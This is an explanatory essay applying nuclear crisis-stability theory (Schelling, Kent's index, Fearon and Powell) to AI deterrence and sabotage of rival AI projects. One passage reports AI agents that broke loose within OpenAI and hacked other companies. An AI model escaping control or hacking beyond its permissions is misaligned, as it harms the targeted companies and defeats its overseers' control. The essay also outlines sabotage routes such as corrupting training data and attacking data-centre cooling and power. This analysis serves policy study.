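# Crisis stability and first-mover incentives under AI deterrence

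## What crisis stability means and how it applies to AI projects

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains enough from attacking first to make attack attractive. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s while trying to understand how two nuclear-armed countries might enter a war that neither had planned. Since 2025, writers on AI policy have applied the same reasoning to AI projects. They expect governments to fear that a rival will build an AI system powerful enough to dominate everyone else, and to respond by threatening to sabotage or attack the project building it. AI deterrence is an arrangement in which states use such threats to restrain each other's AI development. A government facing these threats might wait, strike the rival's project first, or rush to complete its own before anyone can stop it.

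### How vulnerable bombers became a danger to their owners

In the early 1950s the United States could deliver atomic bombs only by aircraft. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned to send its bombers to bases in Europe when a crisis began, fuel and arm them there, and fly on to the Soviet Union. Michael Gerson's chapter in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) describes a study of those bases that Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, led for the Air Force. To save space, crews parked the bombers close together, near fuel tanks and repair shops, so sending them there to prepare for war would have made them a concentrated target. Wohlstetter calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers sent overseas.

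Making the bombers safer would take years and a great deal of money, so in the meantime the Eisenhower administration planned to launch them as soon as a Soviet attack looked imminent. The plan was sensible for one side considered alone, but analysts saw a danger when they supposed that Soviet planners, whose bombers were also vulnerable, would reason the same way. In a 1954 internal RAND paper, Wohlstetter and his colleague Fred Hoffman wrote that a fragile force would make both countries trigger-happy, and that "a vulnerable SAC is an urgent invitation." Gerson points out that this view of Soviet planners was an inference, since Americans knew very little about Soviet thinking. James Acton, another contributor to Colby and Gerson's volume, reports that Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on striking before an American attack, in part because Soviet leaders were convinced that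 the Americans planned to do the same to them, which partly supports the inference.

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a country deters attack with the force that would remain after one, whereas most commentators of the time thought that nuclear weapons on both sides made war irrational more or less automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had written that ten American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with unacceptable force after absorbing an attack, and Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a force must clear to provide it. The force has to be affordable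 and safe to operate in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses and destroy its targets despite any shelters. A missile submarine hidden at sea is a clear example, although Wohlstetter warned that submarines would have trouble with the third hurdle, communication.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked with RAND, extended the theory. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he modeled how each side's fear of the other's fear might keep growing. He held that a balance is stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back, whoever goes first, and that equal arsenals do not ensure this. This led him to the counterintuitive view that weapons that can only kill people are "good," because nobody gains by firing them early, while weapons that can destroy the enemy's missiles are "bad,"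 because they reward whoever shoots first. The same logic explains why Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary in the 1960s, could tell senators that he was pleased to see the Soviets building forces that America could not destroy.

Crisis stability depends on the first-strike advantage, which is the difference between a state's outcome when it attacks first and its outcome when its rival does. A large first-strike advantage becomes dangerous when leaders start to think that peace is no longer possible. It does not by itself make attack attractive, because peace may be far better than either kind of war. Schelling (1960) wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that deterrence therefore has to make starting a war look worse than having no war, and also make it look like bad insurance against a war that the other side may be about to start.

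Arms-race stability is the condition in which neither side gains enough from building faster to make racing attractive. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* gives the example of the dreadnought, the British battleship of the 1900s that transformed naval power and set off a building race with Germany that lasted until the First World War. Acton thinks that crisis stability and arms-race stability are one phenomenon on two timescales. A state afraid of a first strike can launch within minutes, raise its alert level within days, or build more weapons over several years. (His definitions are narrower than the ones here, because they count only pressures that come from fear that the other side will use nuclear weapons first.) With AI, the timescales may merge because the rival fears the development itself, so a few months of very fast development could be both an arms race and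 a crisis.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

In a preemptive attack, a state strikes because it believes the other side is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967. In a preventive attack, a state strikes because it expects the balance of power to worsen later. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor was preventive. Iraq had no bomb and was not about to attack, but Israel expected it to be able to build one later.

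The difference matters in law, which generally accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defense but usually not a preventive one. It also matters for intelligence. Before a preemptive attack, leaders need to judge whether the enemy has decided to move, which they can in principle learn from good intelligence. A preventive attack requires them to forecast what a rival will be able and want to do years ahead, which is partly unknowable because the rival may not have decided yet. In either case, attacking looks more attractive as the threat seems more certain and the advantage of acting first seems greater, but the political damage can outweigh even a considerable military gain.

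### AI deterrence and the MAIM proposal

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put forward in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

In their account, states turn to sabotage when a rival seeks a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. The clearest warning sign is automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human work. Other states would feel threatened whether the project succeeded or its builders lost control of it.

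*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalating response to a rival's AI project, starting with espionage and then covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data so that the finished system performs poorly. Next come open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes on data centers and power plants, and finally wider hostilities against other targets. The paper describes missile strikes as probably unnecessary.

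The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) combines a descriptive claim with a recommendation. The descriptive claim is that states already have the motive and the means to disable each other's AI projects, so MAIM is the default whether or not anyone chooses it. The recommendation is that states manage this default by making the escalation ladder clear to each other, placing data centers far from cities, forgoing heavy fortification and accepting inspections. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes the aim as turning unstructured preemption into a steadier form of deterrence.

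Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a similar world, which they call "Threat of Sabotage," in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, though they favor an international halt to dangerous AI development instead. They add that security at the leading projects would have to be tight enough to keep advanced systems away from terrorists but loose enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage the projects.

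Two differences between nuclear and AI deterrence affect how nuclear terms apply to AI. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas a state practicing MAIM acts before its rival's project is finished. Also, a state whose data center is wrecked cannot use it to retaliate. It would have to use hackers, missiles or bombers that exist independently of the AI project, so the stability of an AI standoff depends partly on those forces.

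The second difference is in terminology. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM preemption, but most sabotage of an unfinished AI project would be preventive in the sense given above, since the attacker fears what the rival could do with the system later. The distinction is less clear if a government believes its rival would use the system to dominate others almost as soon as it was finished. That government would see the last weeks of development much as Israel saw Egyptian troops in 1967.

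As of December 2026, governments have reasons to take crisis stability between AI projects seriously. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, who want AI development stopped, recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) that by March Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation-state, and that in July AI agents that had broken loose within OpenAI began hacking other companies. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework, in one of its systems. Evaluators now try to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced work, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing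 us all* (Franzen, 2026). The tools of sabotage are also in use. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) records that the US government has acknowledged cyber operations during its 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. These developments don't put any state on the verge of a decisive strategic advantage, but they do give a defense ministry grounds to ask what a rival's data centers are doing.

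### Striking and sprinting

A state under AI deterrence faces two temptations. One is to strike the rival's AI project or the forces that threaten its own. The other is to sprint, which means rushing to finish or deploy an AI system before the rival finishes or intervenes. How strong each temptation is depends on whether the state is ahead or behind.

| | Strike | Sprint |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | To keep a follower from catching up, or to disable the forces that could hit the leader's data centers | To finish before anyone can sabotage the project, and to make a temporary lead permanent |
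| **Follower** | To stop the leader while an attack can still work | To overtake the leader, or at least avoid falling hopelessly behind, even at high risk |

MAIM relies on the follower's reason to strike. If the leader's next system may decide the contest permanently, a follower that waits could lose its chance to act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

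Leading states may also want to strike. The nuclear precedents that Hendrycks and colleagues cite are mostly of this kind. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. In each case, the proposed target was still catching up. Neither attack took place, so although these episodes are evidence that leading states are tempted to strike, they are poor evidence that those states go through with it.

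Sprinting is attractive because a small lead might grow. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that if automated AI research ran only ten times faster than today's, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A leader who believes this has a strong reason to start early and finish quickly, especially if it expects sabotage. A follower can see the same speedup as a chance to overtake. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials on either side might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of the system to avoid falling behind. By comparison, they note that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test at three in a million.

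A measure that weakens one of these temptations can strengthen another. Schelling saw a version of this problem in nuclear forces. Greater American striking power increased the damage the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked, but in a tense moment it also increased the damage it would suffer if it waited and was attacked, which could make an early strike look like the cautious choice.

If a leading state moves its main AI data center under a mountain, a missile strike on the finished site would accomplish little, so the follower would have less reason to try one. But the leader could then speed up its AI development with less fear of interruption. Because the follower can foresee this, it has a new reason to attack during construction, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data center.

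Inspection can likewise make a first strike either less or more likely. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air, to show that neither was preparing a surprise attack. The Soviet government refused, arguing in part that an aggressor could use the same information to plan one. Inspectors at an AI project might reassure a follower that no automated research was under way, but they might also learn exactly where the cooling plant was, which could help the follower attack it. If they found instead that the leader was a few weeks from success, their report would give the follower a reason to strike at once.

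## When fear of being struck first leads both sides to strike

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, uses an encounter between a householder and a burglar to explain how two governments that both prefer peace might go to war. The householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets the burglar, who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but they may still shoot each other.

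The argument assumes that attacking by surprise brings a small advantage, too small to make war better than peace. Each government also sees some chance that the other will attack anyway, through error or panic or because it secretly prefers war, and this gives it a reason to strike first. Its rival can work this out, so the rival has to allow for an attack made in self-defense as well as one made out of aggression. That gives the rival more reason to strike first, which the first government can also work out. Schelling notes that business partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with the money are in the same position.

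### The threshold for attacking

In a simple version of the model, a state chooses between attacking and waiting, and only losses count. The state loses nothing if both sides wait, *a* if it attacks while its rival waits, *c* if both attack at the same moment, and *b* if it waits while its rival attacks, where *a* < *c* < *b*. The state believes its rival will attack with probability *p*.

Expected cost of attacking = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pc*

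Expected cost of waiting = *pb*

Attacking is cheaper when *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

In this formula, *a* is what a state loses by attacking a rival that would have stayed quiet, and *b* − *c* is what it loses by waiting for a rival that was about to attack. Schelling gives the same rule as odds in a footnote, where a state should hold back as long as *p*/(1 − *p*) is smaller than *a*/(*b* − *c*).

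If *a* is 60, *b* is 100 and *c* is 80, the state should attack only if it thinks its chance of being attacked is above 75 percent. If cheap, deniable sabotage lowers *a* to 10 while *b* and *c* stay the same, the threshold drops to 33 percent. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real attack.

The first-strike advantage, *b* − *a*, is 40 in the first case and 90 in the second. The threshold also depends on *c*, the cost of a simultaneous attack. With *a* at 60 and *b* at 100, the threshold is 63 percent if *c* is 65 and 92 percent if *c* is 95.

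### When fear feeds on itself

Schelling tested whether this fear would keep growing by giving each side a known probability of attacking irrationally. In his main example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. Each side can then tolerate up to a 50 percent chance that the other will attack irrationally.

If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking a rival that plans to wait is worth 0.40, so both wait. At 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.10, so both attack and end up with 0. The risk of attack jumps at a threshold between these cases instead of rising gradually. Mutual fear adds nothing to the original 20 percent below the threshold, but makes attack certain above it. One dangerous side is enough to make both attack. If one side's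 chance of irrational attack is 80 percent and the other's is 20, the safer side attacks in self-defense, and its rival, knowing that, attacks too.

A long confrontation can cross the threshold even when each day is fairly safe. If a rival has a 5 percent chance of attacking irrationally at each opportunity, the chance of at least one such attack passes 50 percent at the fourteenth opportunity. In the version of the game where the sides take turns, whoever moves first then attacks immediately, because both sides can foresee how the sequence would end.

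Schelling showed how false alarms can make rational governments gradually more afraid of each other. A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has good reason to act on weaker evidence too.

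Whether this process settles down depends on how strongly the two sides react to each other. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake rises by half a point when the other's rises by one point. An outside event that initially raises the first side's chance by one point will end up raising it by about 1.33 points and its rival's by about 0.67 points. If each side instead reacted by more than a full point, the increases would keep growing. Both would be safer if they agreed to demand stronger evidence before striking, but neither could easily observe the other's standard.

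False alarms can have ordinary causes. The *Introduction* to the 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies and strategic stability recounts an incident from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a bear set off an intrusion alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota. Alerts spread through the region, and at Volk airfield in Wisconsin the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake. An officer noticed the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

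An AI developer may find it harder still to tell an attack from an accident. Training runs fail because of software bugs, faulty chips and poorly chosen settings, and a competent saboteur would try to imitate one of these. A government that expects sabotage will probably blame more of its failed runs on a rival, and will sometimes retaliate for attacks that never happened.

Schelling's model also has cases in which a state gains by giving up the ability to attack by surprise. Suppose one side has a 60 percent chance of attacking irrationally and the other, safer side has a 20 percent chance. For the safer side, attacking is worth 0.20 and waiting 0.12, so it attacks. Its rival anticipates this, and both get 0. If both know that the safer side could never attack by surprise, attacking is worth nothing to it and waiting is worth 0.08. It waits, and its rival no longer has a defensive reason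 to attack.

### Backing down

A government in a crisis can often concede, an option that Schelling's two-choice model leaves out. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) identified four general conditions that together guarantee that a game never ends in a nuclear exchange, even though striking first carries an advantage. He concluded that the usual theory focuses too narrowly on first-strike advantage, which is only one of several interacting factors.

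In the earlier example, suppose that conceding brings a loss of 40 and reliably ends the danger. When *a* is 60, attacking brings a loss of at least 60 whatever the rival does, so a frightened state should concede. When *a* is 10, attacking is best only if the chance of a rival attack is between 33 and 43 percent. Below that range the state should wait, and above it the state should concede. More fear can therefore make an attack less likely, as long as conceding is tolerable.

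Under AI deterrence, conceding may be tolerable for only one side. A leader could concede by pausing its project. It would lose time and money, and the pause would reassure the follower only if the follower could check it. A follower would concede by letting the leader finish. If the follower expects the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, conceding could look nearly as bad as an attack, so having that option would do little to keep the follower from striking.

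There is also a limit to how much two well-informed governments can fear a first strike at the same time. Suppose they act in turn, so they cannot attack simultaneously. With *a* at 60 and *b* at 100, attacking brings a certain loss of 60, while waiting brings an expected loss of 100 times the chance that the rival strikes first. Each side should attack only if that chance is above 60 percent. But only one of them can strike first, so the two chances cannot add up to more than 100 percent, and at least one side has no reason to attack. Once its rival sees this, the rival no longer has a reason to fear being struck first.

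This protection weakens as more states join, because each has more potential attackers. If an attack by any one of three states would start a general war, all three could face a 67 percent chance that another state would strike first. *M* states are safe by this reasoning only if the threshold is above (*M* − 1)/*M*. With cheap sabotage, where *a* is 10, the threshold in this turn-taking game is 10 percent, so the argument fails even for two states. The argument also assumes that governments judge the odds correctly, which would be hard in a crisis over secret AI projects.

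### An index of first-strike stability

In the 1980s Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general working at RAND, tried to measure the temptation to strike first. He explains his reasoning in his 2008 RAND memoir. Like Schelling, he thought that leaders in a crisis would compare attacking with waiting and being struck, as well as with peace. The standard analysis of deterrence considered only the comparison with peace.

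Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, compared how American and Soviet forces would fare under this test. Kent and David Thaler turned the comparison into a single number the following year, in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*. They began by defining what a nuclear war would cost each side:

Cost = damage to own side + 0.3 × (1 − damage to the other side)

Damage is the destroyed share of what a country values, including its population, war industries and leadership. The second term counts damage a country fails to inflict. Kent gave it a weight of 0.3 because he assumed each side would care more about limiting its own losses than about hurting the enemy. If both countries lost 70 percent, the cost to each would be 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

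The index is then a product of two ratios:

Index = (US cost of striking first ÷ US cost of striking second) × (Soviet cost of striking first ÷ Soviet cost of striking second)

An index of 1 means neither side can reduce its costs by striking first, and an index of 0 means at least one side could strike first at no cost.

In an example with two identical countries whose forces are vulnerable, the attacker loses 50 percent and the victim 80 percent. Going first costs 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.56, and going second costs 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.95. The ratio of these costs is 0.59 for each country, and the index is 0.35. If both countries instead have forces that mostly survive an attack, so that the attacker loses 70 percent and the victim 75 percent, the costs become 0.775 and 0.84, and the index rises to 0.85.

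By Kent's measure, putting nuclear forces on alert improved first-strike stability, because submarines at sea and bombers ready for takeoff are harder to destroy. This contradicted the belief, still common today, that alerts make war more likely. Arms reductions could make matters worse if, for example, a country cut its submarine fleet without keeping a larger share of the remaining boats at sea. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) found that nationwide missile defenses generally eroded stability too. Overall, Kent judged American and Soviet forces to be fairly stable, since neither side could reduce its own losses much by striking first.

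The index covers only the forces. Kent left out psychological stress, misleading information and mistaken judgments of intent, which he regarded as causes of crisis instability that nobody could quantify. Davis (1989) instead modeled how people make decisions, in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*.

Multiplying the two ratios also hides which side has more to gain by striking first. An index of 0.5 could describe two countries that would each cut their costs by about 30 percent by going first, or one country that would halve its costs and another that would gain nothing. Schelling's model suggests that the lopsided case could be more dangerous, because both sides attack if even one is over the threshold. Kent used the index mainly to compare alternative forces, which is safer than treating a particular value as the level of danger.

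Other analysts extended this work beyond two countries. Best and Bracken (1995), in *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, measured the incentives of all the major nuclear powers in every possible coalition. Canavan, in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, found that three-sided confrontations create incentives to strike and to preempt, and that these incentives grow as forces shrink.

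### What a first strike on an AI project would do

A nuclear first strike would destroy weapons that could retaliate, but sabotaging a training project usually leaves the victim's hackers and missiles intact. A state that expects to be sabotaged therefore gains little protection by sabotaging its rival first.

Suppose successful sabotage sets a project back six months. Country A sabotages country B's project, and three weeks later B's hackers do the same to A's. Both have lost six months, and going first has gained A only three weeks. In the model, *b* is now close to *c*, because B ends up about where it would have been if both had attacked together. The striker's loss, *a*, also rises, because B's reply has set A's own project back six months.

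| Situation | *a* | *c* | *b* | Attack if the chance of a rival attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap sabotage, with a weak or uncertain reply | 10 | 80 | 100 | 33% |
| The victim can reply quickly and in kind | 60 | 80 | 85 | 92% |
| The sabotage also disables the victim's cyber forces | 10 | 80 | 140 | 14% |

Most of this improvement doesn't depend on making sabotage expensive. If *a* stayed at 10 and only *b* fell to 85, the threshold would already be 67 percent.

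But B's reply has to come soon enough to matter. If automated AI research ran at ten times today's pace, a three-week head start would equal about thirty weeks of progress at the current rate. The reply also has to reach its target. After attacking, A would expect retaliation and could disconnect its data centers or close the security holes that B's hackers relied on.

Deniability can have much the same effect as disarming the victim. If B cannot tell who ruined its training run, it has nobody to punish even if its hackers are intact, so *a* stays low. Deniability matters less when there is only one plausible culprit. In a contest between two countries, B might retaliate on suspicion, which would make sabotage less attractive to A but false alarms more dangerous.

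The classic first-strike problem returns when one attack can destroy both a government's AI project and its means of reply. This becomes more likely as AI systems such as Anthropic's Mythos take over offensive hacking. A government might rely on such systems and run them in the same data centers that train their successors. An attack on those data centers would then hit its cyber forces as well as its project. The victim could not stop its rival from continuing alone, which is why *b* is so high in the last row of the table. A government could reduce this risk by keeping copies of its finished models elsewhere, since running a model generally takes far fewer chips than training a new one.

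An attacker could also target a rival's cyber forces instead of its AI project. A leader worried about sabotage might see the follower's hacking units as the obvious target, much as bomber bases were in the 1950s. If the follower expected such an attack, it would have a reason to use its access to the leader's data centers before losing it. Both sides would then be acting from the fear Schelling described, even if the follower had no AI project worth attacking.

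A surviving nuclear arsenal may not remove these temptations. The *Introduction* raises the possibility that a state attacking by non-nuclear means would expect its victim to hesitate before using nuclear weapons in response, even if the attack damaged the victim's nuclear forces. A government would presumably hesitate longer over a ruined training run. To deter sabotage, it probably needs a way to respond on a similar scale that would survive the attack.

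In formal work on AI competition, "preemption" can also mean deploying AI before a rival does, rather than attacking the rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), for instance, models two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The model covers sprinting to deploy first and does not measure the temptation to sabotage the rival's project.

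Kent's formula can give a rough idea of that temptation if damage to AI projects replaces damage to countries. Suppose first that the victim can always reply, and that both sides lose 80 percent of their projects whoever starts. The penalty is then 0.86 for going first or second, and the index is 1. Now suppose that the attack disarms the victim, so that the attacker loses only 10 percent and the victim 80. The penalty is then 0.16 for going first and 1.07 for going second, and the index falls to about 0.02. These numbers are again illustrative.

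Kent's formula also assumes that peace has a cost of zero, so war is always worse. This assumption is safer for nuclear war than for AI, because a government may regard its rival's undamaged AI project as a threat in peacetime as well. If it gives that threat the same weight of 0.3, peace has a cost of 0.30 and a disarming attack has a cost of 0.16, so attacking is the better choice. The government then has a preventive motive, and would attack even if it were certain that its rival would not.

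## Why a state might attack before a rival's AI project succeeds

A government with a preventive motive may see the months before a rival's AI project succeeds as its last chance to act. Strategists call the period in which an attack could still work a "window of opportunity", and the period in which a state is exposed to a stronger rival a "window of vulnerability". A state that is behind in AI might think that its window of opportunity is about to close and a window of vulnerability is about to open.

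It is not obvious why a rival's AI project should lead to an attack. War destroys things that both sides value, so both should prefer some bargain that roughly reflects each side's strength. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. Another is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it.

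In Fearon's account of preventive war, a rising state would gladly promise to behave well later in exchange for being left alone now. But once it is stronger, it can get more by threatening war, and no court or police force can hold it to the promise. The declining state foresees this and attacks while its chances are still good. It may do so even without expecting an invasion, because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept."

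Fearon gives Germany's fear of Russia before 1914 as an example. German leaders expected the Russian army to keep growing. A stronger Russia might never have attacked, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but everyone would have known that the promise was unenforceable. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

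A state might attack even if neither side misjudges the other and both governments agree about who is gaining power and how fast. A state leading in AI might sincerely intend to leave a rival's government alone after gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but the rival would still have to ask what would hold the leading state to that intention.

### The condition for preventive war

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. His reasoning gives a condition under which a state would attack preventively.

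Suppose two states, one declining and one rising, compete over something such as territory, trade or political influence. In every period they divide a prize worth 1, and each values the next period at *D* times the present one, where *D* is between 0 and 1. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*, but from the next period its chance falls to *p* − *S*. War reduces the declining state's payoff by *d* and the rising state's by *r* in every period from then on.

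Value of attacking now = (*p* − *d*) / (1 − *D*)

The rising state will try to prevent the attack by offering concessions. In the present period, it can offer at most the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, it could fight and expect 1 − *p* + *S* − *r* per period, so nobody would believe a promise to settle for less. It can therefore credibly promise the declining state at most *p* − *S* + *r* in each later period.

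Best value of waiting = 1 + *D*(*p* − *S* + *r*) / (1 − *D*)

Attacking is better when *D* × *S* > (1 − *D*)(1 − *p*) + *d* + *D* × *r*

The left side is the coming loss of power, discounted because it lies in the future. On the right, (1 − *D*)(1 − *p*) reflects how much the rising state can concede today, and the other two terms are the losses each side avoids by not fighting. The rising state's losses matter because the more it would lose in a war, the larger the share it will leave its rival to avoid one.

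If *D* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5, the prize is worth 10 over all periods, and a cost of 0.1 per period adds up to 1, the value of the prize for one period.

| Cost to each side per period | Loss of power needed to make attack worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.02 (cheap sabotage) | 10 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 27 points |
| 0.2 | 48 points |
| 0.5 | 111 points, which is impossible |

With costs of 0.1 each, attacking is worth 4 to the declining state. If it stands to lose 30 points, waiting is worth at most 3.7, so it attacks. If it stands to lose 20, waiting can be worth 4.6, so a peaceful deal is possible. The declining state has only 50 points to lose, so once the costs pass about 0.21 each, no shift in power makes attack rational. The table therefore gives a simple reason why sabotage is a more plausible response to a rival's AI project than war.

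The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. If war costs each state 0.1, a 40-point loss in a single period makes waiting worth at most 2.8, compared with 4 for attacking. If the same loss is spread evenly over four periods, the rising state can raise the value of waiting to about 4.75 through a series of concessions. The danger therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI might shift power.

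The thresholds in the table are high because they assume that the rising state offers as much as it credibly can. In Fearon's own version, the rising state sets the terms in every period and concedes only enough to keep its rival from fighting. The condition then becomes *D* × *S* > (1 − *D*)(1 − *p* + *d*), and with *d* at 0.1 the threshold falls from 27 points to about 7. Real bargaining would probably fall between the two, so a rising state that concedes little is more likely to be attacked than one that shares its gains.

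A declining state would have no reason to attack early if it could commit to fighting later, when the rival makes demands. Nuclear weapons may come close to making that commitment possible. Fearon himself argues, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that a nuclear-armed state could resist coercion on important enough issues, even from a rival with AGI. If he is right, *S* is much smaller between the United States and China than people who talk of world domination suggest.

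Powell also describes a reason to attack that does not require a sudden shift in power. If a state must spend heavily forever to preserve the balance of power, it may conclude that a single attempt to remove the threat by force would cost less. A follower that had to build ever larger data centers just to keep pace could reason this way even if it never fell further behind.

### When an attack only buys time

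The model assumes that an attack settles the contest permanently, but destroying a data center usually doesn't, because the victim keeps its researchers, copies of earlier models and the ability to buy more chips.

Suppose that a rival's success would cost the declining state 0.3 per period, starting in the next period. With *D* at 0.9, preventing that loss forever is worth 2.7. Delaying it by *n* periods is worth only a fraction of that:

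Share of the benefit gained by delay = 1 − *Dⁿ*

A delay of one period gains 10 percent of the benefit, or 0.27. A delay of three periods gains 27 percent, and a delay of seven gains just over half.

Cheap sabotage costs 0.02 per period in the table, or 0.2 in total. If it stopped the project permanently, it would be worth trying with at least a 7 or 8 percent chance of success. If it delayed the project by one period, the chance would need to be about 75 percent. This calculation leaves out retaliation, any concessions the rival might make, and what the attacker could do with the extra time, such as finish its own AI project.

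The feared shift may also never happen, because the project might fail or the finished system might be useful but not decisive. If the shift has probability *g*, the declining state should replace *S* with *g* × *S* in the condition for attack. A 50 percent chance of a 50-point loss counts as 25 points, just under the 27 needed when the harm from war is 0.1 for each side. If the harm from sabotage is 0.02 for each side, even a 20 percent chance of the same loss would be enough.

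A state may therefore attack despite serious doubts about success if the attack would cost it little. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues similarly in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He writes that conventional war is always expensive, so a poor chance of success usually deters it, but that some attacks on AI projects would cost so little that a government might try them with hardly any hope of success.

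### Attacking on suspicion

Governments choose whether to start weapons programs, but they can't easily stop economic growth. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explored this difference in *Known Unknowns* (2014), using a model in which a state chooses whether to invest in a military program that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can clearly see any investment, there is peace, because the state knows that investing would provoke a preventive war, so it doesn't start the program.

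MAIM's supporters expect it to work in roughly this way. Hendrycks and colleagues think the vulnerability of AI projects can discourage states from starting the most dangerous ones, in which case few attacks would be needed. They insist that they are not calling for attacks on foreign AI facilities.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace breaks down when a state's investment in weapons is hard to see. The state may then hope to complete its program in secret and present the result as a *fait accompli*. Its rival knows this and may attack without firm evidence that a program exists. The more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that was not arming. Their main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched partly over weapons programs that Iraq had already abandoned.

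A simple example shows why a state might attack by mistake. Suppose a follower would lose 100 if a leader secretly completed a decisive AI system, and would lose 10 by carrying out sabotage that always works. The follower should attack once it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the secret project exists. If its estimates are accurate, about nine in ten attacks made just above that threshold will hit a leader that had no such project. If the follower would lose 50 by carrying out the sabotage, it should attack only when it puts the chance above 50 percent.

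Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe studied the timing of such attacks in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, one state can work on nuclear weapons over many periods, while its opponent sees its effort and progress only imperfectly. The opponent has good reason to delay war while the program seems far from success, since the program may stall on its own. War becomes attractive when intelligence suggests that success is near. Because intelligence can be wrong, the opponent may attack a program that was not close to success, or wait until the other state already has the bomb.

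AI is a hard case for both models. A uranium enrichment plant has few uses, but a large data center may be training a commercial chatbot, a hacking system or the next generation of AI researchers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated, and often so similar, that verifying an arms control agreement would expose states' military and economic secrets. The leading state would face the same problem if it wanted to prove that it wasn't seeking military power. It also has commercial reasons to build more data centers, so giving in to a threat of attack would mean losing commercial benefits as well as a potential weapon.

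### RAND's estimate of the risk

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), published by RAND, is the most detailed study of preventive attack over AI. It examines what would happen politically if rapid progress toward AGI continued, using a framework of variables built from research on earlier power shifts and applied to three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

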